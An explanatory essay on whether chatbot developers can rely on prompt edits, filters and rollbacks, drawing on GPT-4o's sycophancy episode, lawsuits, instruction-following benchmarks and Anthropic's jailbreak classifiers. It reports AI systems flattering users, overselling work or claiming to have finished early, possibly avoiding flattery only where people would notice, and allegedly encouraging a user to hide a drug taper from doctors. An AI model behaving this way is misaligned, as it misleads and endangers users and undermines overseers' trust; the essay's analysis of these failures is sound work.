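# Surface-level chatbot patches as proportionate defense in depth

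## What a surface-level patch is and what the dispute is about

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model with several layers of software and written instructions around it. When the chatbot misbehaves in public, its developer usually changes something around the model rather than the model itself, by rewriting the instructions, adding a check that blocks certain answers, or restoring an earlier version. These changes are surface-level patches. A developer can make one in a day or so, whereas finding out why the model learned the behavior and training it out can take months.

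People disagree about whether developers should be content with such patches. Supporters argue that patches are a proportionate answer to harms that are mostly small, and that they add protection that will still be useful when the harms are larger. Critics argue that a developer that always stops at the patch never learns how to find out what its models are disposed to do, a skill it will need later, when mistakes do more harm.

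### The parts of a chatbot

Suppose a furniture shop has built a customer service chatbot, and it agrees with every complaint. A customer writes that a table came a week late. The chatbot apologizes and promises a refund, although the delivery record shows the table arrived on time.

The core of the product is the trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. A large model has many billions of them. The developer first trains a base model to predict the text in a very large collection. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps for ChatGPT. The company fine-tunes the base model on sample answers from humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses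 more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. How much each signal counts relative to the others shapes the model's final behavior.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the customer. The shop's prompt might include the chatbot's name, the returns policy and an instruction to be friendly. Some products use a "developer prompt" for the same purpose. The model receives this text along with the customer's message, so adding one sentence to the prompt can change its answers immediately, without any training.

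A filter is a separate check that blocks some requests or responses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, describes several designs. The simplest to set up is a language model instructed to classify text as harmful or harmless. A developer can also train a smaller model for this purpose. It takes longer to build but costs less per message and can check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. When a filter flags a message, the system may withhold the reply, alter it, end the session or pass the conversation to a human reviewer.

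Customers talk to the version in service, which is one particular set of weights with its prompt and filters. A single product name can cover a long series of versions. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in roughly its first year.

### Three patches for the shop

A surface-level patch changes how a deployed chatbot behaves without changing its trained weights in response to a fault. It can be a system prompt edit, a filter or a rollback.

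With a prompt edit, the shop adds a line: "Check the delivery record before you accept that the shop is at fault." This changes the text the model receives but not its weights. If the model follows the new line, it stops promising refunds for tables that came on time. The line doesn't cover customers who complain about the color.

With a filter, the shop uses a second model to check each draft reply and hold back any that offers a refund the order record does not support. The chatbot still writes the same drafts, but customers no longer see the ones the filter holds back.

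In a rollback, the shop replaces the April version with the March one, which did not have the fault. This fits the definition less obviously, because the chatbot now runs on different weights. But the shop has trained nothing in response to the fault, and it has learned only that the fault arose between March and April. If it builds the May version by the April recipe, the chatbot may well start agreeing with everyone again.

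A developer can combine a surface-level patch with a change to the model itself. When an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night and began a full rollback the next day.

### Disposition, diagnosis and repair

The unearned refunds are outputs, and the disposition behind them is a trained tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations, including ones the model has not yet encountered. More than one disposition could produce the same refunds, so the shop cannot identify the disposition from a list of bad refunds, however long. The model may have learned to agree with whatever the person writing to it believes, in which case it would also wrongly tell a customer that an indoor lamp is safe in the rain if the customer seemed to think so. Or it may have learned to bring conversations to a quick and friendly end,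 in which case it might promise a delivery date that it had no grounds for.

Ryan Greenblatt attempts this kind of inference for real systems in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He describes AIs that oversell their work, or stop early and claim to have finished. He speculates that such faults come from one general tendency to try to look as though they have performed well, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking". If he is right, a developer who corrects the faults one at a time is treating symptoms of a single cause.

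Diagnosis means finding what in training, or in the surrounding system, produces a behavior, and then testing that explanation. The shop might suspect the star ratings customers give after each chat, since it used them as a reward signal and people tend to give five stars to a chatbot that has just promised them money. To test this, it could train a copy of the model without the ratings and see whether the copy still gives in, both on refunds and on the lamp. Repair means removing the cause, wherever it lies. If the ratings are responsible, the shop would drop them or give them less weight, and train again.

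Changing a model's weights does not always repair it. The shop could instead fine-tune its model on a few hundred polite refusals of refunds. Refunds would probably fall, but the model might still agree about the lamp. The Frontier Model Forum says current safety training has a related weakness, in that it changes surface-level behavior but not the model's underlying capabilities, so sometimes only dozens of harmful examples are enough to undo it. This kind of retraining falls outside the definition of a surface-level patch, but some of the same doubts apply to it.

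OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that involves all of these notions. The company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Researchers compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not, and found that the reward signal for the Nerdy style scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit had also grown at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy instructions, so it counts as a disposition and not just as obedience to a prompt.

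To fix the problem, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added a line to the developer prompt in Codex, its coding tool, to reduce mentions of goblins. OpenAI already knew the cause when it added this patch.

### The two arguments

The case for patches runs as follows:

1. The harms that chatbots now do are low-stakes, meaning small enough, and reversible enough, that a developer can correct them after seeing them.
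2. Patches reduce these harms quickly and cheaply.
3. Each patch adds a layer of protection.

So patches are adequate now and worth keeping later.

Developers have said much of this themselves. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI commits to mitigating each risk in proportion to its impact and to how much the company can affect it today. It also adopts defense in depth, which means using several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Its listed layers include safety training and monitoring after release, so OpenAI does not claim that patches are enough by themselves. Sam Altman, its chief executive, stated the premise about stakes in an April 2025 TED interview, transcribed by The Singju Post. He said the company learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low." He also said that mistakes are much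 more serious once an AI can act on a user's computer, which ties the premise to chatbots that mainly talk.

The premise that a patch adds a layer of protection fits some patches better than others. A filter adds a layer, but a rollback replaces one version with another and leaves the shop with the same number of protections.

The case against habitual reliance on patches has four premises:

1. A patch leaves the disposition unexamined.
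2. Once the symptom is gone, so are the pressure to find its cause and some of the evidence.
3. Diagnosis is a skill that needs practice and tools.
4. Patches will not suffice when the stakes rise.

So developers who only patch will be unprepared.

Once the filter stops the refunds and the accounts department stops complaining, the shop's manager might move the one engineer who was curious about the ratings to the checkout page. If the filter discards the drafts it blocks, the shop also loses part of its record of the model's mistakes. Two years later, the shop might let a newer version of the model approve supplier invoices. A supplier overcharges and insists that the price is right, and the model agrees. The refund filter does not cover invoices, and nobody at the shop has ever traced any of the model's behavior back to its training.

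Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, expressed a worry close to the first premise when GPT-4o began to flatter people. He told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals were clearly not the ones the company wanted it to have. Withdrawing the model would end the flattery without explaining how it came to have those goals.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, makes a more sweeping criticism in its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. It argues that engineers cannot fix the root of such problems at all, because modern AIs are too complex and too poorly understood, and that the best developers can do is proceed by trial and error and "patch local issues". This is hard to reconcile with the argument from habit, because if nobody can diagnose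 a model, a developer loses little by failing to practice. The argument from habit requires diagnosis to be hard but learnable. OpenAI describes it in roughly that way at the end of the goblin account, where the company calls the ability to investigate odd behavior quickly important for its researchers and says that the investigation gave them new tools for auditing models.

The argument for patches is that a developer facing a particular fault does well to patch it. The argument against reliance is that developers should not make a habit of patching every time and never going further. Both can be true. The shop can install its filter on Monday, because refunds are costing it money, and spend the next month finding out how the star ratings affected the model. A single incident can therefore settle very little. If a prompt edit stops a chatbot's flattery overnight, that supports patching that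 fault, but judging the habit would require knowing what the same developer did afterwards, over many faults.

The two sides do disagree about the word "adequate". A critic of habitual patching can accept it if it means that the patch has reduced the harm to a tolerable level, but not if it means that the developer may stop working on the problem.

### When the fault is not in the weights

So far, the fault in the shop's chatbot has been something the model learned. But suppose an employee had caused it by adding "The customer is always right" to the system prompt. Deleting that sentence would repair the chatbot because it removes the cause, even though it leaves the weights unchanged, as a patch does. Retraining the model not to follow its instructions would be a roundabout way to fix the problem.

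Real products have faults of this kind. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them in the weights. First, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. Then a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, instead of clearing it once after an idle hour as intended. Finally, a new line in the system prompt limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words. Anthropic reversed the first and third changes and fixed the bug. These were full repairs, and they required careful diagnosis. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug. They found the harm from the word limit by removing lines from the prompt and measuring the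 effect of each, until one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic added the word limit to the prompt because Claude Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. Wordiness is a disposition of the model, and Anthropic also addressed it through training and product design. The word limit itself then became a fault, and deleting it fixed the problem.

Developers do not always know which layer caused a problem. After the first fix to GPT-4o, an OpenAI employee attributed the flattery to the system message, in a post recorded by Simon Willison (2025). Within days, OpenAI was pointing to the reward signals in training. When the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, its maker xAI blamed a code update and removed the code, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. But according to MIRI, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, complained that Grok's problems lay deeper, in the underlying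 model. The furniture shop would be in the same position when it found the Christmas sentence. It could delete the line and see refunds fall, but it would still have to ask the chatbot about the lamp to check for a deeper cause.

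## When a response is proportionate to the harm

Once the shop has deleted the Christmas line and seen refunds fall, it has to decide how much more trouble to take. That depends on how much harm the fault could still do and on what the extra work would cost. A response is proportionate if its cost, delay and side effects are reasonable given the harm it prevents. The expected harm from a fault is the product of four quantities:

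expected harm = rate × people exposed × severity × duration

The rate is the share of exposed people whom the fault harms in a given period, such as a week, and the duration is the number of weeks the fault stays in service. Severity is harder to measure because it needs a common scale for a wasted afternoon and a death. But a developer comparing responses to the same fault can just count the people harmed, because the severity is the same for each response.

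### A rare fault in a large product

In the spring of 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose that a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, which is an invented rate. That would be 5,000 people a week. If the developer takes four weeks to find the cause and retrain the model, the fault harms 20,000 people in the meantime. If a patch stops it in four days, the number is about 2,900.

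Even a poor patch does well by this measure. Suppose a prompt edit goes out on the fourth day and prevents only 80% of the harm from then on, and a retrained model without the fault replaces the patched one at the end of the fourth week. The total is then about 6,300, less than a third of what it would have been without the patch.

Suppose the developer settles for the 80% reduction and cancels the retraining. The fault still harms 1,000 people a week. After about 18 weeks the total passes 20,000, which is more than if the developer had waited four weeks for a complete repair. After a year it is about 54,000. Speed is a very good reason to patch, but it doesn't justify cancelling the retraining if the patch is incomplete.

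The example also shows that rare harms can still be numerous at this scale. OpenAI would have 5,000 serious harms a week from this fault. If the furniture shop's chatbot serves 400 customers a week and has the same fault at the same rate, the shop can expect one serious harm in about five years, and it might reasonably do nothing beyond a simple patch.

Side effects also grow with the number of users. With 500 million weekly users, a filter that wrongly withholds a useful answer from one user in 1,000 would do so to 500,000 people a week. This is a nuisance for someone who wanted help with a recipe, but if the filter looks for signs of distress, some of those people may have been asking where to get help. The side effect of a rollback is losing whatever the newer version did better.

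Duration is harder to estimate than it looks because a fault can return in the next version. Diagnosis is valuable partly because it can prevent these recurrences, which a comparison made in the first week tends to leave out.

### What "low-stakes" means

The case for patches assumes that developers can correct harms after seeing them. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, developed a technical version of this idea in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He wanted to study how to find a good training objective without also having to guarantee that a model never fails catastrophically. He therefore considered low-stakes situations, in which "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In these situations, the system's average behavior matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

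His formal definition has an AI making T decisions in a row. The symbol ρ stands for the most that any one decision can change how well things turn out, supposing that the AI behaves well afterwards. The symbol k stands for the delay before training catches up: when the AI makes a decision, its developer has trained it on everything up to k decisions earlier. The goal is for the AI's total shortfall, compared with an AI that behaves as intended throughout, to grow no faster than

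ρ × k × √T

up to a constant factor. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many decisions raise this limit only tenfold, and the average loss per decision shrinks. Christiano adds that the limit means something only when ρk, the damage AI systems can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Most chatbot answers about sofas are low-stakes, but an answer that persuades someone to stop taking a medicine they need is a single decision that people care about a great deal. Christiano's definition excludes a chatbot that gives such answers if we read it in plain English, but may include it if we read it formally, because even several thousand deaths can be small next to a total that covers the whole future of human society. His own example of what low stakes rule out is AI systems that quickly corrupt their training or seize resources from humans. So a developer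 can truthfully call its chatbot low-stakes in Christiano's formal sense even if it irreparably harms some users.

Christiano also thought a low-stakes world could still be dangerous, because things might deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Flattery could cause harm similarly on a much smaller scale, through months of agreeable replies to the same person, each of which looks harmless.

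Christiano is optimistic about the low-stakes setting because the AI can be retrained. When it meets new kinds of input it may behave badly for a while, but its developer trains it on those inputs and it adapts. If each mistake does little harm, the total harm during adaptation is also small. Christiano concedes that he cannot prove this for neural networks, since the known proof requires a simpler kind of mathematical function, but he expects something similar to hold.

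A patch alone leaves out that mechanism. When the shop's filter holds back a refund, the model learns nothing, so the delay, k in Christiano's notation, never ends. The engineers may learn even if the model doesn't, and a long series of prompt edits could be seen as a crude sort of training. But a prompt edit mainly covers the cases its author thought of, and Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect errors in other cases to shrink. A patch fits his scheme better as a way to limit the damage during the delay, while the developer uses the errors to train the next version.

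Retraining helps only if the objective is right, and Christiano regards finding a good one as the main remaining difficulty. For example, OpenAI used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the flattering version of GPT-4o, and later concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Retraining on more of the same ratings would probably have produced more flattery. Besides the rollback, the company promised to change its core training techniques and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Those changes come closer than the rollback to addressing the difficulty Christiano identifies.

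### The case for learning from use

OpenAI makes the strongest practical case for learning while the stakes are small, in the same statement that commits it to defense in depth. The company used to think of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a sudden moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, earlier systems would teach developers little, and the only way to practice for AGI would be to treat those systems with more caution than their abilities warranted. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator it at first withheld for fear of misuse.

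OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with AGI as one point along the way. On this view, each system is similar enough to the next that developers can learn from its failures. They cannot find all of those failures in advance through theory and laboratory tests, so they have to release systems and watch what happens. Release also gives society time to adapt. A company that keeps its weaker systems to itself would miss the chance to learn while mistakes do the least harm, and would have less experience by the time the stakes are higher. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

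Much of the argument for iterative deployment is persuasive, but it depends on the next system being similar to the present one, and OpenAI itself describes insights from earlier models as useful "but not definitive" for later ones. It also depends on developers learning from the faults they find. A developer that patches a fault without learning from it has accepted the risks of release but lost much of the benefit, so the argument is a poor defense of patching out of habit.

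The number of people exposed while a developer learns also matters. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes finding new failures during limited internal use of a long-running model, pausing access, and building new tests, training and monitoring before restoring it. The company cites this as support for iterative deployment, and it is good support because OpenAI learned a lot while exposing few people. A developer may well learn more by releasing an update to 500 million people, but the harm would be much greater if something went wrong.

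Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the statement soon after it appeared in March 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it subtly pushed the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard would be hard to meet for a harm that builds up slowly, such as flattery. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April.

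### From a matter of tone to a matter of health

OpenAI first described the flattery, or sycophancy, largely as a fault of personality. It said the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" and acknowledged that such conversations could be unsettling and cause distress. Its remedies included giving users more ways to adjust the chatbot's personality. By that description, the harm was widespread but mild, and a rollback within days was an ample response.

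Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show possible signs of a mental health crisis. In October 2025 Sam Altman said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* used this figure to calculate that 0.07% of them is about 560,000 people. The other figures in the last column come from the same calculation.

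| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, since one person can show several signs. The message figure for suicide covers a wider category than the user figure, because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases.

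When a condition is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. Suppose 100 people in a million are in crisis, and a detector finds 90 of them but also flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It will flag about 1,090 people, only 90 of whom are in crisis.

Even with perfect counts, we would not know whether ChatGPT had made anyone ill. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal, and some will talk to a chatbot about it. Perhaps ChatGPT made some of them worse and helped others. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or who happened to receive different versions. A developer could first give an update to a random portion of its users and check whether signs of crisis become more common in that group over the following weeks.

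OpenAI had clinicians grade its models' replies to difficult conversations. They found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations about severe mental illness, and 52% fewer in those about self-harm or suicide. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so these numbers are rough, but they are evidence that GPT-4o often answered people in serious trouble worse than a later model could. On an automated test of mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 scored 92%, while the version released that August scored 27%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains, though, that the company built the new tests around cases its models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

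At 500 million users, OpenAI's percentages imply that up to 1.1 million people a week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. If all the serious harm fell on them, the invented rate's 5,000 cases a week would mean that the chatbot seriously harmed about one in 220 of them. If it harmed one in 200,000 instead, there would be five or six cases a week. The published estimates are compatible with either figure, but the two would justify very different amounts of work.

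OpenAI's response went well beyond a patch. It trained the model further with help from more than 170 clinicians, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, widened access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It estimates that undesirable answers fell by 65% to 80% in actual use, compared with the August version. These measures suggest that OpenAI no longer saw the problem as one of tone.

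### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Users and bereaved families have claimed in court that ChatGPT caused harm. In November 2025 a group of plaintiffs asked California's courts to handle eight such cases together. They alleged that OpenAI had designed the product to foster psychological dependency, including through "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". A judge of the Superior Court of California agreed to coordinate the cases, which by then numbered twelve, and paused them until a trial judge took over (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The order does not decide whether the allegations are true.

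By June 2026 the coordinated proceeding had grown to at least 18 suits, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, and Florida had become the first state to sue. Eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the attorneys general's main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The attorneys general cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

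One later case is especially relevant to the premise about stakes. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, worried that her medication was affecting her speech in job interviews. Her parents allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping the drug over about 25 days and at times encouraged her to keep this from her doctors. She died in February. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that The New York Times examined her chats and found she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. According to the complaint and press reports, the chatbot sometimes reassured her instead of urging her to get medical help at once. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it no longer offers that older model. No court had ruled on the allegations when City News Service reported them.

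If the parents are right, this harm took weeks to develop, and no later correction could undo it. It also happened nine months after OpenAI rolled back the flattering update. The rollback restored an earlier GPT-4o, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its consumer app until February 13, 2026, the day after Wan is thought to have died. Several of the suits concern GPT-4o's behavior throughout its time in service, so the fault may have continued after the April episode ended.

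OpenAI disputes that its product causes such deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. As Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company answered that his misuse of the chatbot had caused or contributed to the harm, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back to age 11. The family's lawyer called this disturbing. A court that hears the case will have to ask what would have happened to an already vulnerable boy without the chatbot. OpenAI's percentages do not show what would have happened without it across the whole population.

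Some of the people allegedly harmed never used the product. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, and both estates claim that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled on procedural grounds that his estate's suit could continue alongside hers in state court (*OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Legal Newsline). The same day a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked for several weeks. His former girlfriend claimed that ChatGPT had fueled his delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her (*ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). If claims like these are true, a count of weekly users understates the number of people exposed. It would also understate the number affected by the sexualized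 images that Grok made of real people.

Lawsuits cannot supply the missing rate, because lawyers choose cases they think they can win, many people who are harmed never sue, and some who sue will fail to prove their claims. But lawsuits could establish severity. One proven case of this kind would show that a fault first described as a matter of tone can do irreversible harm. For now, the premise that chatbot harms are low-stakes seems right for the typical bad answer but unproven for the worst ones.

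### Who judges the stakes, and when

In the first days after a fault appears, the developer is almost the only party able to judge what response is proportionate, because it holds the conversation records and knows what changed in the latest version. But it also has a commercial interest in the decision and has to make it quickly, usually from complaints and a few alarming screenshots. Clinicians, regulators and courts make their own assessments later. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, but it took six months to publish estimates of how many users were in crisis, and it was still facing new lawsuits after eighteen months.

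A developer can reasonably patch on a first guess about severity, because most patches are cheap and easy to reverse. To decide that the patch is enough, the developer needs a better estimate, which means keeping the records and paying someone to study them. The shop could get this estimate by phoning a few dozen customers who had used its chatbot. OpenAI had to agree with clinicians on what counts as a bad answer to a person in crisis, and then build tests for it.

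Developers make a judgment about stakes when they choose which safety tests to run. Until October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm, but not emotional reliance or other mental health emergencies. In April 2025, an update could have passed all of them and still been dangerous to someone who was losing touch with reality.

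## What system prompts, filters and rollbacks have achieved in practice

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users passed OpenAI's tests. OpenAI then applied two patches, a system prompt edit and a rollback, within about a day of each other, and published a fairly detailed account of what had gone wrong. The case is therefore good evidence of what these two patches can do.

### Five days in April 2025

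OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

Before a release, OpenAI scores the new model on fixed sets of questions, checks it for dangerous answers, has experienced staff chat with it, and gives it to a small number of users to see how they like it. The fixed tests generally looked good, and so did the trial with users, but some of the staff testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. People at the company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and none of the tests that decided a release measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the good results, despite the testers'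 concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was unlikely to catch this particular fault. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being flattered.

OpenAI monitored the new version of GPT-4o over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt. It did not publish the wording, but a user had extracted the prompt before and after the change, and Willison (2025) compared the two. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user’s vibe", and the new one included the line "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The flattering version was gone about five days after its rollout began.

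The prompt edit was fast, but it is hard to say how much flattery it stopped. OpenAI says it made the edit to reduce much of the harm quickly but gives no figure, and the edit had been in place for less than a day when the rollback started.

OpenAI later confirmed that the instruction to match the user's vibe had not caused the fault, although the edit and an OpenAI employee's comment blaming the system message had made it look like the obvious cause. Willison notes that other observers thought the phrase had been in the prompt since long before the fault appeared. A new instruction can counteract a tendency that the old one did not create, so a developer can infer very little about where a fault came from from the fact that a prompt edit works.

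OpenAI did not know what had caused the problem, but it did not need to know in order to roll back the update. A week after the release, it still had only an "early assessment" that the changes together, including the added signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen the memory feature make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It had not isolated any one change as the cause, which would probably have required training several versions of the model, each with one change left out. Going back to the old version took a day, but it also removed improvements such as the use of more recent data.

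### What the rollback left in place

After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to discuss the idea as a metaphor, but said there was no evidence that any human is literally a god. The answer was sensible, but one exchange could not show how the restored version behaved with other users.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, provides better evidence. OpenAI tested the models on conversations that resembled real use and scored each answer for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with the new model among free users and 75% less common among paying users. GPT-4o was therefore still giving sycophantic answers between three and four times as often as its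 successor, after the rollback and after OpenAI had adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service.

The improvement came from training, in which OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5. According to the system card, OpenAI chose this approach because system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

These numbers have limitations. OpenAI designed the scoring and also trained the model on such scores, so GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer. The trials with real users were preliminary. OpenAI's accounts also give no score for the update it withdrew, so we cannot calculate what share of the flattery the rollback removed. Still, a difference of three to four times is large and suggests that the April patches ended an unusually bad episode but left a milder form of the same fault in place, which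 matters for the lawsuits over GPT-4o.

Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, warned at the time in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) that a full solution would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, also warned that telling a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it to avoid flattery only where people would notice. The GPT-5 results support Koyejo's view and show that training could produce a useful improvement within a few months. They do not resolve Adler's concern, because a test for recognizable flattery could miss flattery that people wouldn't notice.

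OpenAI also promised to change how it approves updates. It would block releases over behavioral problems such as sycophancy and unreliability, even when the metrics looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to staff testers' impressions, consider an extra trial phase for users who opt in, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The August system card shows that OpenAI did start testing for sycophancy. The company apparently kept testing when it later made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an announcement in which the company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy after that change. The user who started the thread complained that "Great question!" now appeared where it hadn't before. The tests matter more in the long run than the rollback, which did nothing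 to stop a later update from bringing the flattery back.

### How well models follow their system prompts

OpenAI did not say how well its Sunday-night edit worked, but researchers have since measured how reliably models follow system prompts in general. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark*. In one part of the test, the user's message conflicts with a rule in the system prompt. The rule might forbid the word "example", and the user might then ask the model to say it, or invite it less directly by asking for "a couple of examples".

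The models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of these conflicts on average. When the conflicting instruction was hidden in material that a tool had fetched, such as an email the user wanted summarized, they followed the user's instructions only 69.6% of the time. Overall scores for individual configurations ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company with some commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but they found that the best models nearly always followed the right instructions.

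Suppose the furniture shop uses an average model and adds its line about checking the delivery record. If the test is a fair guide, the model will ignore the line in roughly one in six or seven conversations where a customer pushes against it. Most customers don't push, so the overall failure rate would be much lower. That rate is probably good enough when the risk is an unearned refund on a table. The shop could also word the rule more strictly, but McCauley and colleagues found stricter wording helped some models and not others.

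*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested whether eight models give special weight to an instruction because it comes from the developer. It used 41 pairs of contradictory instructions, about matters such as the language or format of an answer, and compared putting one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message with putting both in the user's message. Three of the models followed the developer's instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, by 15 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 26 and 29 points for two Llama models. All three are openly available models of the sort that a small business might run for itself.

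In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), adding a line that told the model to follow its instructions carefully brought no improvement. Some prompts that gave the model a personality reduced its reliability, by up to 8.2% on one measure. If the shop has told its chatbot to play a cheerful character, that might make the line about delivery records a little less effective.

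A prompt edit may also become less effective when the developer changes models. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main had got worse in tests of whether it put system instructions ahead of conflicting user messages, and said it would work on a fix. The shop could therefore move to a newer model without changing its prompt and find that the old fault had come back. It would need to repeat its tests after each change of model.

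All of these experiments tested one written instruction against another. In the GPT-4o case, the new prompt was working against the model's training, and users got flattery without asking for it. The benchmark figures are therefore at best a rough guide to that case. OpenAI's remark that prompts have less effect than training is more relevant, but OpenAI gave no measurement of the prompt's effect by itself.

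### What a filter can stop, and at what cost

Anthropic has published unusually full results for a filter it uses to prevent its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To build the filter, the company wrote rules about what is allowed, had Claude generate many examples of permitted and forbidden text, and trained smaller models to tell them apart. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for instance, but not one for mustard gas.

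Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of a filter on 10,000 artificial requests, all designed to get past a model's safety training. Claude answered 86% of them without the filter and 4.4% with it, so the filter stopped about 95% of the requests that would otherwise have succeeded. These requests were much harder to deal with than ordinary ones, so the 86% does not mean that Claude usually answers dangerous questions.

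Running the system with this protection took 23.7% more computing. The share of harmless requests that Claude refused also rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Anthropic later reduced both the added computing and the wrongful refusals. In the newer system, a check that uses very little computing screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1%. During a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or about 500 in a million, compared with 3,800 in a million at the earlier system's rate. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, made 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk weakness.

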